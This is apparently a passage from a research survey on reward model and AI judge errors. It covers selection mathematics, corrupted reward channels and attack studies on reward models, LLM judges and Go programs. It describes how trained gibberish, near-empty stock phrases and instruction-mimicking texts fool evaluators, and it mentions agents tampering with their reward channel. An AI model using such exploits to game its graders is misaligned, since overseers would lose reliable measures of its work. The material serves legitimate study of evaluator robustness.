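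With a 1/x³ tail, one answer in a billion initially has an error above 1,000. If training makes such answers appear once in a hundred, the average score rises by about 15, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats from the original distribution. If training instead favours answers with errors above a million, they need to appear only once in 100,000 for the same gain, and the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. The true score barely changes, because almost every answer is the same as before and the few new ones are no better. If scores were normally distributed, a divergence of 0.0003 nats could raise the average by only about 0.02 standard deviations.

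To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open models, and 16,000 texts from a chatbot with one of them. The scores looked mostly normally distributed, though one plot was ambiguous. They also ran an adversarial search for high-scoring inputs. A policy that produced the best input from this search 1% of the time would have moved more than 13 nats from its starting point and gained only about 0.02 in average score. A heavy tail requires high scores that are not too rare, so a reward model can give high scores to some absurd inputs without having a heavy tail. For example, Zhang and colleagues' attack found gibberish that scored highly, but a chatbot would presumably almost never produce it by chance.

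### Errors that depend on the true score

Light tails are reassuring only if the error is independent of the true score. Kwa and colleagues give a small counterexample. True scores are standard normal, and the evaluator makes no errors on options worth more than 1 or less than −1. On the mediocre options in between, its errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. These errors are light-tailed, and they average zero at every level of true score. Yet a proxy score above 6 comes from a truly excellent option about once in a billion draws, and from a mediocre one about once in 800. However strict the selection becomes, the average true score of the winners therefore levels off at 1, whereas independent normal errors would have let it rise without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but a mediocre option worth nearly 1 needs a smaller error to clear the bar than one worth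 0, so the better mediocre options come to dominate.)

Even a small departure from independence between error and true score can make the outcome much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true score, but has a thicker tail for worse options. As selection gets stricter, the average true score of the winners falls without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the independence assumption, and finds that the outcome depends on how error and true score are coupled as well as on how heavy the tail is. In one of its examples, the options that the evaluator overrates most have a lower true score when the tail is lighter.

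Kwa and colleagues also use dependence to explain the decline in true score that Leo Gao and others measured when they optimised hard against small reward models. Independent, light-tailed errors would not have produced this decline. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the features that cause large errors may also make answers bad, though they had no direct evidence.

### Why a small average error is not enough

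Developers check an evaluator on held-out examples before using it, but this check can miss rare errors that a large search can still find. Suppose true scores run from 0 to 1, and the evaluator is perfect except on one answer in 10,000, which is worthless but scores 1, slightly above everything else. The evaluator's mean squared error is 0.0001, and a test on random pairs would include a bad answer only about once in 5,000 comparisons. Best-of-n sampling picks a bad answer whenever it draws one, which happens about 0.1% of the time with 10 samples, 63% with 10,000, and more than 99% with 50,000.

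Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a theorem about regret, the shortfall in true score compared with a good reference policy. If ε² is the evaluator's mean squared error on answers from the starting policy, then up to constants the regret of best-of-N is at most

R·C·log(R/ε) / N + √(N·ε²)

R is the highest possible score, and C measures how much the reference policy relies on answers that the starting policy rarely writes. As N grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, but the second term grows because the sample is also more likely to contain an overrated one. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the regret grows in proportion to √(N·ε²), so the second term is not a loose estimate.

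They saw the same pattern in practice on a set of school mathematics problems. As N rose, best-of-N with an open reward model first improved the accuracy of the chosen answers and then reduced it. Their alternative chooses at random among well-scored answers, giving higher scores a better chance but capping how strongly it can favour any answer. Its performance then stays at or above a guaranteed level however many samples it draws. But every method has cases in which the evaluator's errors lead to regret of at least a quarter of √(C·ε²), however much computing it uses.

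Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to measuring a reward model by squared error, because doubling all of its scores would change the error but none of its choices. They instead measure how often the model picks the wrong answer from a pair, and they judge the selected answer by its win rate, which is how often its true score beats that of an answer from the starting policy. By that standard, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method. Too large an N still hurts performance, and a small pairwise error still doesn't guarantee a small regret in true score. They also doubt that a numerical true score exists when raters only compare answers. If it doesn't, the V in U = V + X is partly a convenience for reward models, although it is a fact about the game for a Go program's value network.

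### What a given amount of data can support

More comparisons should make a reward model harder to exploit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove how much improvement a given number of them can support. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true score with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of all answers relevant. The developers have M pairwise comparisons, and training may move the policy at most K nats from a starting policy that knows nothing about the scores. The expected gain in true score is then at most

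σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit from K follows from a general inequality, which gives t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2 for any positive t. Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ, which minimizes the bound, gives gain ≤ σ√(2K). The limit from the data comes from counting answers. M comparisons include at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than find the best of those 2pM. The best of that many normal draws averages at most σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

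If σ = 1, p = 0.001 and M = 1,000,000, then 2pM is 2,000, log(2,001) is about 7.6, and the data limit is √15.2, or about 3.9 standard deviations. The KL limit equals this at K = 7.6, which corresponds to best-of-N with N around 5,400. Beyond that point, a larger KL budget can't raise the ceiling, and more data raise it very slowly. Doubling M to two million raises it from 3.9 to about 4.1, and reaching 5 would take about 134 million comparisons.

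Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the limit, but the construction requires p√(2M) to be at least 4. With p = 0.001 that takes at least 8 million comparisons, so the upper limit of 3.9 in the example may not be attainable. The theorem also makes the strong assumption that scores are independent, which means that learning about one answer reveals nothing about a similar one. A real reward model is trained to generalise between similar answers, and the theorem can account for that generalisation only through p.

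The predicted dependence on data nevertheless fits the experiments by Aouad and colleagues well. A 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human raters and labelled pairs of answers. The researchers then trained proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest average true score that best-of-N reached at any N. A curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. When they added noise that flipped about a third of the labels, the curve explained 95% to 96%.

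The fit is weaker evidence for the exact formula than it seems. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as the square root of log M (99.0% against 99.2%), though the square root did better for the larger ones. The measurements also cover only the best N for each proxy, which the experimenters could find because they had the true scores.

The theorem limits the gain but doesn't itself prove that true scores ever decline. The proxy that Aouad and colleagues use in their construction can't cause a decline, because it gives each answer its expected true score given all the data. An answer that appears in no comparison therefore gets an average score. A policy that maximises this proxy has an expected true score equal to its proxy score. Its gain levels off once the data run out, and optimising harder never lowers its expected true score. This is Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy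 carried out perfectly. Actual reward models extrapolate, so they can give a very high score to an answer unlike any in their data.

An uninformative proxy is also harmless in this model, since it picks answers of average quality. This holds only when an average outcome is harmless. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents that choose among outcomes in the world, most of which are far worse than leaving things as they are. An untrained robot just falls over, but a superintelligent robot that maximises the output of a randomly initialised network would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary pattern, probably with disastrous results. The paper gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed proxy of this kind causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they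 want. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount makes it useful.

### Corrupted rewards

All of these results assume something about the errors, such as their tails or their average size. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, ask what an agent can do with no such assumption. They start from the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states and each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. They then add a corruption function C, so that the agent observes

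R̂(s) = C(s, R(s))

instead of R(s). This one function covers faults with very different causes. A program in a boat-racing game circles a lagoon hitting the same targets, and collects points while losing every race, because its designers rewarded the wrong thing. A household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Another agent hijacks the channel and sends itself the maximum. In each case C turns a low true reward into a high observed one, and the formalism draws no line between a bad specification, a faulty sensor and tampering.

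Everitt and colleagues prove that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy, so no agent can do well in all cases. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which a state truly worth r is worth 1 − r, and adjusts the corruption function so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to one per time step whatever it does, so it can do better in one only by doing worse in the other. Armstrong and Mindermann used a similar trick to make a preference indistinguishable from its opposite.

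The robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower. That reading may be corrupt and the shower worthless, in which case the robot should go and bake cakes. Or the reward for cakes may be the corrupt one, and the shower really is worth 1. The robot can't determine from observed rewards alone which is true.

Solving this problem requires some assumption about the corruption, for instance that some states are certainly uncorrupted and only a few of the others are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues show that even then, an agent that reasons carefully about which rewards to trust can still do almost as badly as possible. Optimising less strictly, by choosing at random among the high-scoring options, helps more. If 1,000 options score above some threshold and 10 of them are corrupt, a random choice is corrupt 1% of the time, whereas a strict maximiser always picks a corrupt one if those 10 score highest.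 Richer data can also help, and can sometimes completely remove the effect of a systematic sensor error.

### The same error from either fault

This mathematics does not depend on why the evaluator is wrong. Suppose the agent that was meant to count diamonds gives a score of 8 to a scene with three diamonds and five pieces of cut glass. The true score is 3, so the error X is 5. X is the same whether the agent mistook the glass for diamond or recognised it and valued it just as highly, and so are the tail of the errors, their dependence on the true score and the regret from choosing that scene. The theorems therefore predict how far selection will favour cut glass, but not whether the agent misperceives the glass or misvalues it.

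A slightly richer model separates errors that change between looks from errors that stay fixed. If the changing part has variance a and the fixed part has variance b, averaging k independent looks leaves an error variance of a/k + b. If a and b are both 1, a hundred looks reduce the variance from 2 to 1.01, and more looks can reduce it by at most another 0.01. But either kind of error can come from perceiving or from valuing, so the source of the remaining variance is as ambiguous as the source of a score that survives the correction test.

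## Attack experiments on reward models and AI judges

Attack experiments search for answers that a real evaluator overrates. They measure how large its errors can get, whereas the mathematics of selection takes those errors as given. The gibberish attack by Zhang and colleagues needed only its target's scores.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Zhang and colleagues mainly targeted Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model on RewardBench 2. A language model trained to raise this model's scores would normally start from readable text and stay close to it. To search further from such text, the researchers scrambled the attacking model's answers before the reward model scored them. In one version of the attack, a Qwen model wrote the answer and the researchers decoded its token numbers with the Llama vocabulary, in which the same numbers stand for other pieces of text. In the other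 version, the attacker and the target shared a vocabulary, and a fixed random shuffle swapped each token for another. Either way, a fluent answer reached the reward model as nonsense. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations to train the attacker to write answers whose scrambled versions scored well.

The test used 100 new prompts, with eight responses each. An attack counted as a success if the gibberish scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues also ran both versions against a sister model built on Qwen3-8B.

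| Text scored | Llama-based model: mean score | Beat GPT-5 | Qwen-based model: mean score | Beat GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Trained gibberish, mismatched vocabularies | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Trained gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

Scores are comparable only within a column. Against the Llama-based model, all 800 responses from the shuffled version succeeded, so the attacker had learned an attack that works regardless of the prompt. The same version was less reliable against the Qwen-based model, where it succeeded at least once on 94 of the 100 prompts.

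Random tokens scored low, so the reward model did not give high scores to all nonsense. Shuffling alone did not produce the high scores either. Before training, the attacker's shuffled answers averaged −18.15, and only about 1% of them beat GPT-5. A developer who tested the same reward model on random tokens would have seen low scores and had no reason to worry.

The trained gibberish is repetitive, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether its short repeated fragments produce the high score. They took the responses from the mismatched-vocabulary attack on the Llama-based model and truncated them at each multiple of 256 tokens. The shortest pieces had negative average scores, and the averages for longer ones fluctuated at modest positive values. The average was still about +7 at 1,792 tokens, but above +30 at the full 2,048. The early fragments are therefore not enough on their own, and the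 score doesn't rise steadily as the fragments repeat. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the score depends on the length of the sequence. However, truncating a response also removes its ending, and a reward model of this kind computes its score at the last token, so the jump could come from how the responses end. The attacker also learned only from scores for whole responses, so its training didn't favour beginnings that score well alone.

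An ordinary chatbot may never encounter such text. Zhang and colleagues turned off the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and chatbots do not write through a shuffled vocabulary.

### Readable answers that a reward model gets wrong

Searching among readable answers raises a problem that gibberish doesn't, which is that an answer with a high score may simply be good. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second reward model to deal with this. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an attacker to write answers that the target scores highly and the second model scores very low. If R₁ is the target's score and R₂ the second model's, the attacker's reward is

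R₁ − λR₂

whenever R₁ is above the target's average for ordinary answers to the same prompt. Otherwise the attacker gets a much lower reward. They tried values of λ between 8 and 12, so a low score from the second model counts for far more than extra points from the target. The attacker needs scores from both models, but not their weights.

The targets were three reward models that did well on the original RewardBench. An attack succeeded if the target scored the attacker's answer above an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one. Four human annotators assessed 50 answers per method without knowing which method had produced which answer. Adv-RM's success rate, based on their assessments, was 100% against the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% against NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% against its 340-billion-parameter one.

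For comparison, a policy trained only to maximise the target's score, for three times the training length that gave the best results, succeeded just 18% to 24% of the time. In a parallel experiment with a simulated rater, such a policy's answers were often good apart from quirks like too much formatting. So there were readable answers that the target badly overrated, but a policy trained only to maximise the score mostly did not yet produce them.

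Each model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the largest model to answers without punctuation. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to other models, and attacks on one Nemotron model didn't transfer to the other. If the models had learned these preferences from human raters, one would expect more overlap, although they weren't all trained on the same data.

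AI judges checked the attacks less reliably than people did. For the 70-billion-parameter target, Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks, while people confirmed 83%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the adversarial answers may fool AI judges too.

A reward model can also underrate a good answer. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) searches for both underrated and overrated answers with a method called REFORM, which builds an answer one token at a time. For underrated answers, a language model trained on the raters' preferences proposes likely next tokens, and the search picks among them mainly by how far each lowers the reward model's score. The answer should stay good while its score falls. For overrated answers, a language model trained on reversed preferences proposes the tokens, and the search raises the score instead. The method needs only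 the reward model's scores and the preference data used to train the two language models.

An answer counted as a reward model error only if GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 confirmed that it was still clearly good or clearly bad, and the reward model ranked it incorrectly against its counterpart. The two controls, random edits and a method that asks a language model to change named attributes of an answer, could find overrated bad answers but failed to find underrated good ones, which REFORM did find. A policy that exploits overrated answers produces odd text that people may notice. Underrated good answers are easy to miss in practice because the policy learns not to write them, so people never see them.

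### Near-empty answers that AI judges accept

An AI judge can accept a bad response even when it has the correct answer. In many training set-ups, the judge receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and only has to decide whether the response matches the reference. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a failure they found by accident when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing fewer than 30 tokens, typically a stock phrase to introduce a solution, which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking as correct.

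They then tried ten such responses on a range of judges and five sets of questions. Some were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and others were stock openings in several languages. This attack requires no access to the judge. None of the ten responses contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive. The average acceptance rates across all responses and question sets were 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, 14.6% for GPT-4o, 12.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Rates varied widely between question sets. Claude 4 Sonnet never accepted a blank response on a set of questions from many subjects, but accepted one on 57.7% of the problems in a high-school competition set.

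Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on normal responses did not reveal its vulnerability to attack. On those responses, it agreed with human graders at a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this problem in a judge they had trained to check answers about images against a list of criteria. The judge was right on 95% of criteria for normal responses. On 1,000 bad responses they constructed, its false-positive rate was 1.5% for irrelevant responses, 11.5% for those that never gave a final answer, and 18% for those that came from probing the judge for weaknesses.

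A weak spot like this affects training only if the policy writes answers that exploit it. In the experiments in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), the policy writes a certain kind of empty answer about 4% of the time and the judge accepts about 10% of those answers, so the policy receives roughly one undeserved reward per training step.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a "null model", which returns the same text whatever the question, could outscore the best verified chatbots on two automatic leaderboards. These leaderboards ranked chatbots by having GPT-4 compare their answers with those of a reference model. Zheng, Pang and colleagues could query the judge but had no access to the leaderboards' questions. Their first attempts, texts that praised themselves or asked for a high rating, won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0.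 A text that imitated the layout of the judge's own instructions had a length-adjusted win rate of 76.8%. Adding a prefix found by random search raised this to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified chatbot. The same approach scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, where the best verified model had 82.6.

### Repairs

The obvious repair is to add the discovered failures to the training data. Bukharin and colleagues tried this on reward models with 8 billion parameters. They added about 1,000 pairs in which an ordinary answer was marked as better than an adversarial one, then retrained from scratch and attacked again. After two rounds their attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before their quality declined, though their peak quality was only slightly higher. The procedure took about three times as much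 computing as standard training.

This is a test against a fresh attack, but the new attack misses the same kind of answer as the old one. Adv-RM finds only answers on which two reward models sharply disagree, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Its failure after two rounds suggests that such answers had become scarce, but answers that both models overrate could be as common as before.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, got a worse result from a similar repair. Their reward model scored replies by an AI counsellor, using preferences from clinical psychologists. They identified the habits that a policy had picked up by exploiting this model, then added about 15,000 preference pairs to the original 30,000. In each new pair, the better reply avoided these habits and the worse one showed at least one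 of them. They retrained the reward model and trained a new policy on it. As before, the policy's reward rose steadily while its results on a separate counselling benchmark improved and then fell. Most of the habits it acquired were new. The old and new reward models were almost equally accurate on test data, at 78.5% and 78.6%.

The two results are compatible. Retraining removes the errors that someone has listed, and a search that isn't restricted to the list finds others. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that REFORM makes models robust in general. They generated variants from 5% of the training pairs and retrained the models on the enlarged set. Accuracy on normal pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. They tested robustness with four preset changes to the test answers, such as padding them or misspelling harmful words, not with a new search.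 The retrained models were more robust on average, but slightly less robust when harmful words were written in capitals.

Retraining has worked best on AI judges with a narrow task. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. A judge with 7 billion parameters trained on this mixture accepted the ten near-empty responses 0.1% of the time, although none were in its training data. Its agreement with human graders was 0.90. Much of the gain came from the ordinary examples, since the same base model accepted 12.6% before any training on grading and 1.1% after training on the 160,000 alone. These acceptance rates are for a fixed list of responses that nobody had tailored to the retrained judge.

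*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) comes closer to a fresh attack, because it trains new policies against a hardened judge. Over ten training runs on mathematics problems, the average number of wrong answers the judge accepted fell from 655 to 42. In one run with the original judge, the policy drifted into gibberish and then into empty responses, which the judge approved. With the hardened judge, the few remaining false positives were coherent but mistaken solutions, such as one that puts an angle of 240 degrees in the wrong quadrant, an error a busy human marker might also miss.

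Other repairs leave the reward model alone and change how the system uses it. One is to average the scores of several reward models, or to subtract a penalty when they disagree. Earlier studies found that such ensembles slow the decline in quality without preventing it. In Bukharin and colleagues' simulated setting, a policy trained on their repaired model did at least as well as one trained on an ensemble. They also found a reason why ensembles fall short. The disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among adversarial answers. A penalty on disagreement therefore adds mostly noise until the policy is already producing adversarial answers.

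Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise unfamiliar answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers, then lower a new answer's score when the network predicts badly. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, using the reward model alone to pick the best of 512 answers gave 71.5% accuracy, down from a peak of 79.3% with fewer samples. With the penalty, accuracy was 81.1%. In one example, the penalty moved a long-winded wrong answer from first place among 1,000 candidates to 996th.

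On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the penalty worked better alone than combined with the reward model. The reward model's choices from 512 answers were correct 1.7% of the time. Adding the penalty raised this to 11.0%, but picking the most familiar answer without the reward model gave 22.1%. None of these tests involved an attacker, and all the candidates were ordinary samples from a language model. An attacker who could query the combined score would presumably look for answers that seem familiar but are still overrated.

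Baldo and colleagues mainly propose updating the penalties as the policy changes. Every five training steps, a language model reads a sample of recent responses, looks for habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and writes a rule against at most one of them. A second model checks every response against the current rules and deducts half a point for each rule broken. In the counselling task, the final benchmark score was 3.80 with these penalties and 3.37 without them. In a creative-writing task, the scores were 60.5 and 54.8. In both tasks, the final score with penalties was also higher than the best score reached without them at any point in training.

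Here the policy's own training keeps producing new attacks, and the defence keeps up with them reasonably well. But the defence can add a rule only after a habit has appeared in several responses. The checker is also an AI judge, of the kind that has accepted blank answers in other studies, and Baldo and colleagues didn't report an attack aimed at it. Zheng and colleagues had earlier defeated a simple safeguard, which was to keep the exact wording of a judge's instructions secret. An attack they developed on paraphrased instructions still won 92.1% of comparisons under the real ones.

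### Misreading or a wrong standard

The 2024 leaderboard attack is the clearest case of misreading. The winning text contained a fake question asking for no output, followed by two empty answers, and the judge, GPT-4, mistook these for the material it was supposed to compare. Because the two answers were identical, it defaulted to its bias toward the first one and never applied its standard for a good answer. The self-praising texts support this interpretation. They were equally irrelevant to the questions, but the judge rejected nearly all of them, so it could recognise a useless answer when it correctly identified which text was the answer.

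That account doesn't apply to every judge. Against two Llama-3 judges, the imitation layout alone won less than 3% of comparisons, and adding the prefix found by random search raised this to about 95%. Because the prefix is meaningless to a reader, it is much harder to say what those judges interpreted it as.

Judges that accept near-empty answers also seem to be misreading them, though in the correction test, oddly, more computation didn't reliably help and removing information did. When Zhao and colleagues had judges reason step by step and take a majority vote over five attempts, Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. When the judge was given only the response and the reference answer, without the question, Qwen2.5-72B's rate on grade-school mathematics fell from 87.6% to zero.

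A plausible explanation is that a judge given the question starts to solve it, then credits the response with the solution. *AdvJudge-Zero* reports a case in which the question asked for an integer with exactly 16 divisors, and the judge approved a gibberish response while asserting that the number was 120. Yu, Wang and colleagues suspected the same thing in their image tasks. Giving their judge the image raised its false-positive rate on responses with no final answer from 11.5% to 14.1%, and giving it the target values raised the rate to 15.7%. In these cases the judge's standard, that a response must contain the right answer, seems sound, but the judge is wrong about what the response contains. The explanation is incomplete, however, because on one set of general questions, removing the question lowered Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

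The redescription test is easy to apply here, since the ten near-empty responses are alike in the one respect that matters. They all lack an answer, and a judge should reject each of them equally often. GPT-4o's false-positive rate on grade-school mathematics ranged from 0.3% for one of them to 53.6% for another. Its verdict must therefore depend on something other than whether the response answers the question, whether through misreading or misplaced credit. (Fuller tests with paraphrases and reordered answers bear on whether an evaluator is coherent, which is a separate matter.)

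Length bias is different because it can arise without any misperception of the answer. In a set of human comparisons that Zheng and colleagues used to check their judges, people chose the longer answer 64% of the time. GPT-4 did so 68% of the time, close to the human rate, and Llama-3-70B did so 78% of the time. Longer answers are often better, so this preference isn't always a mistake, but an evaluator that has learned it will also reward padding. Such an evaluator can correctly represent a padded answer as long and repetitive and still score it too highly, so another look at the answer wouldn't lower the score. It would be applying a standard that it learned correctly from hurried verdicts, but that the same raters might reject on reflection. The extra ten percentage points in Llama-3-70B's figure, compared with GPT-4's, are harder to attribute to the raters.

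Flattery probably belongs in the same category as length. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reward models favoured flattering or deceptively persuasive answers, and they note that such answers can seem more helpful even to a careful reader. But persuasion often works by hiding an error. If a rater and a reward model both overrate a false answer because neither detected the error, they have misread it in the same way. A reward model that gives extra credit for a compliment has not misread the answer. The correction test separates these two cases, since pointing out the error should lower the false answer's score but not remove the extra credit for the compliment.

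Baldo and colleagues' counsellor shows a fault that may not lie in any single score. Without penalties, the share of its replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. One such reply is fine, and a psychologist might reasonably prefer it to a colder one, but the repetition is a problem, and a model that scores one reply at a time can't detect it across conversations. Similarly, in creative writing, almost every story came to include the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

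In what amounts to a correction test, Baldo and colleagues trained the counsellor on conversations that continued from its own earlier replies, so that the reward model saw those replies too. The reward model's score still rose while the benchmark score fell, and some of the same habits came back. Extra information didn't fix the problem, which is some evidence that the reward model's standard was wrong. That evidence is limited, though, because the reward model still saw only one conversation at a time, and it may have learned little from its training data about how repetition should affect a score.

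The gibberish fits neither misperception nor misvaluation well. It plainly fails the redescription test, because random tokens and trained gibberish are equally useless as answers, yet their average scores on the Llama-based model differ by up to 47 points. The correction test doesn't help, because the reward model can't re-examine an answer. Raters can't have taught the model to score this text highly, as they could with long answers, because no rater would choose it. Even so, the error could be either a misperception or a misvaluation.

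The penalty for unfamiliar answers suggests a way to test whether a reward model loses the difference between trained gibberish and a normal answer, or keeps it but fails to use it in the score. The penalty is computed from the model's internal activity, so for ordinary samples that activity must contain some sign that an answer is unusual, even when the final score is high. If the same sign appeared for trained gibberish, the model would have kept the difference without using it. Yu, Wu and Block tested only readable answers to reasoning problems, so their results don't show whether the sign appears for gibberish.

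## Attack experiments on game-playing value networks

Errors in a Go program's value network are easier to confirm than errors in a reward model, because anyone can check the network's prediction of who will win by playing the game out. The best Go programs are also much stronger than any person, so if one makes a blunder that a beginner would avoid, general weakness at the game doesn't explain it.

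In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones. Players call a group dead if its owner can no longer save it, even while its stones are still on the board. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who holds more of the board wins, after White gets a few extra points for moving second.

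The chance of winning from a position depends on who is playing. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) built a position that Black can always win by connecting two black groups whenever White threatens to cut them apart. They then had KataGo, a leading open-source program that trains much as AlphaZero does, play both sides. It lost as Black 40% of the time, probably because a single mistake loses the game. An estimate of 60% for Black would be correct for those games but far too low for a careful beginner who follows the rule.

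### Adding stones that change nothing

Lan and colleagues looked for errors by adding stones that make no difference to the game. They took positions from 99 recorded games and added either one stone or one of each colour inside territory that one side already controlled. They used a stone only if playing it was worth about as much as passing.

Nobody can calculate the exact chance of winning from the middle of a game, so they used a stronger "examiner" to estimate it. This was KataGo with 800 simulations per move. Write s for the original position, s′ for the altered one, v for the estimate of the network under attack and V for the examiner's. A value attack succeeded if

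|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1

|v(s) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15

|v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ 0.5

The added stones must leave the real chances of winning about the same, and the network's estimate must be roughly right before the change and badly wrong after it. Suppose the examiner estimates a player's chance of winning at 85% before the change and 84% after it. If the network's estimate falls from 90% to 20%, the example meets all three conditions.

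A game had about 600,000 altered positions on average, far too many for the examiner to evaluate. But if V changes by at most 0.1 from s to s′, and v(s′) differs from V(s′) by at least 0.5, then v(s′) must differ from V(s) by at least 0.4. The examiner had already computed V(s), so checking for this 0.4 gap first eliminated more than 99% of the candidates.

Lan and colleagues also ran policy attacks, which altered a position so that the program would choose a losing move over a sound one. They tested KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI. When the programs used no search and the attack could add up to two stones, value attacks succeeded in 98% to 100% of games and policy attacks in 92% to 97%. An attack succeeded if it found at least one position in a game that fooled the program, so these rates don't show how common such positions are. Their frequency varied widely from program to program.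 The attack examined about 40 altered positions per game to fool CGI's value network and more than 37,000 to fool Leela Zero's.

Playing strength didn't protect the value networks. KataGo beat Leela Zero in more than 99% of games when both used 800 simulations, but KataGo's value network was easier to fool than Leela Zero's. KataGo was, however, the hardest of the four programs to trick into a losing move.

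The researchers tested the effect of search only on KataGo, using 19 games that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. Value attacks succeeded in all 19 games without search, in 89% with 25 simulations per move and in 58% with 50. Policy attacks succeeded in every game with 25 simulations and in 68% with 50, only two games more than value attacks. The paper's abstract gives 58% for losing moves, but in the results section that is the rate for value attacks.

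Three amateur players then checked 100 of the examples. They quickly confirmed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and agreed about the rest after longer thought. They could always tell that a move was wrong when the network had chosen it without search, but only 70% of the time when the program had searched, because search had already removed the most obvious blunders.

Many policy attacks worked because the networks relied too heavily on the most recent move, which they receive as an input along with the board. Lan and colleagues averaged KataGo's move probabilities over two orderings of the recent moves. This reduced the success of one-stone policy attacks from 84% to 58%, and of two-stone attacks from 100% to 89%. So some of the error came from the record of recent moves, which rarely matters to the game, but most of the error remained.

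The examiner in this method was also KataGo, helped by search and by a hint that made it consider the best move from the original position. A value attack on KataGo counted only if this assisted search disagreed with the network, so the experiment could find errors that search corrects but would tend to miss any that survive 800 simulations. Wang and colleagues also objected that the altered positions are unrealistic, because the move history implies that KataGo has just played a pointless stone. An attacker who could force that move could force KataGo to resign instead.

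### An attack that depends on the scoring rule

Wang and colleagues' attacker played whole games with ordinary legal moves. They trained a small, randomly initialized network by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo, and it learned only from its own moves. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the weights. Each time the attacker began to win regularly, the researchers replaced its opponent with a stronger version.

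The first successful attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It secured one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, and the attacker ended the game by passing too.

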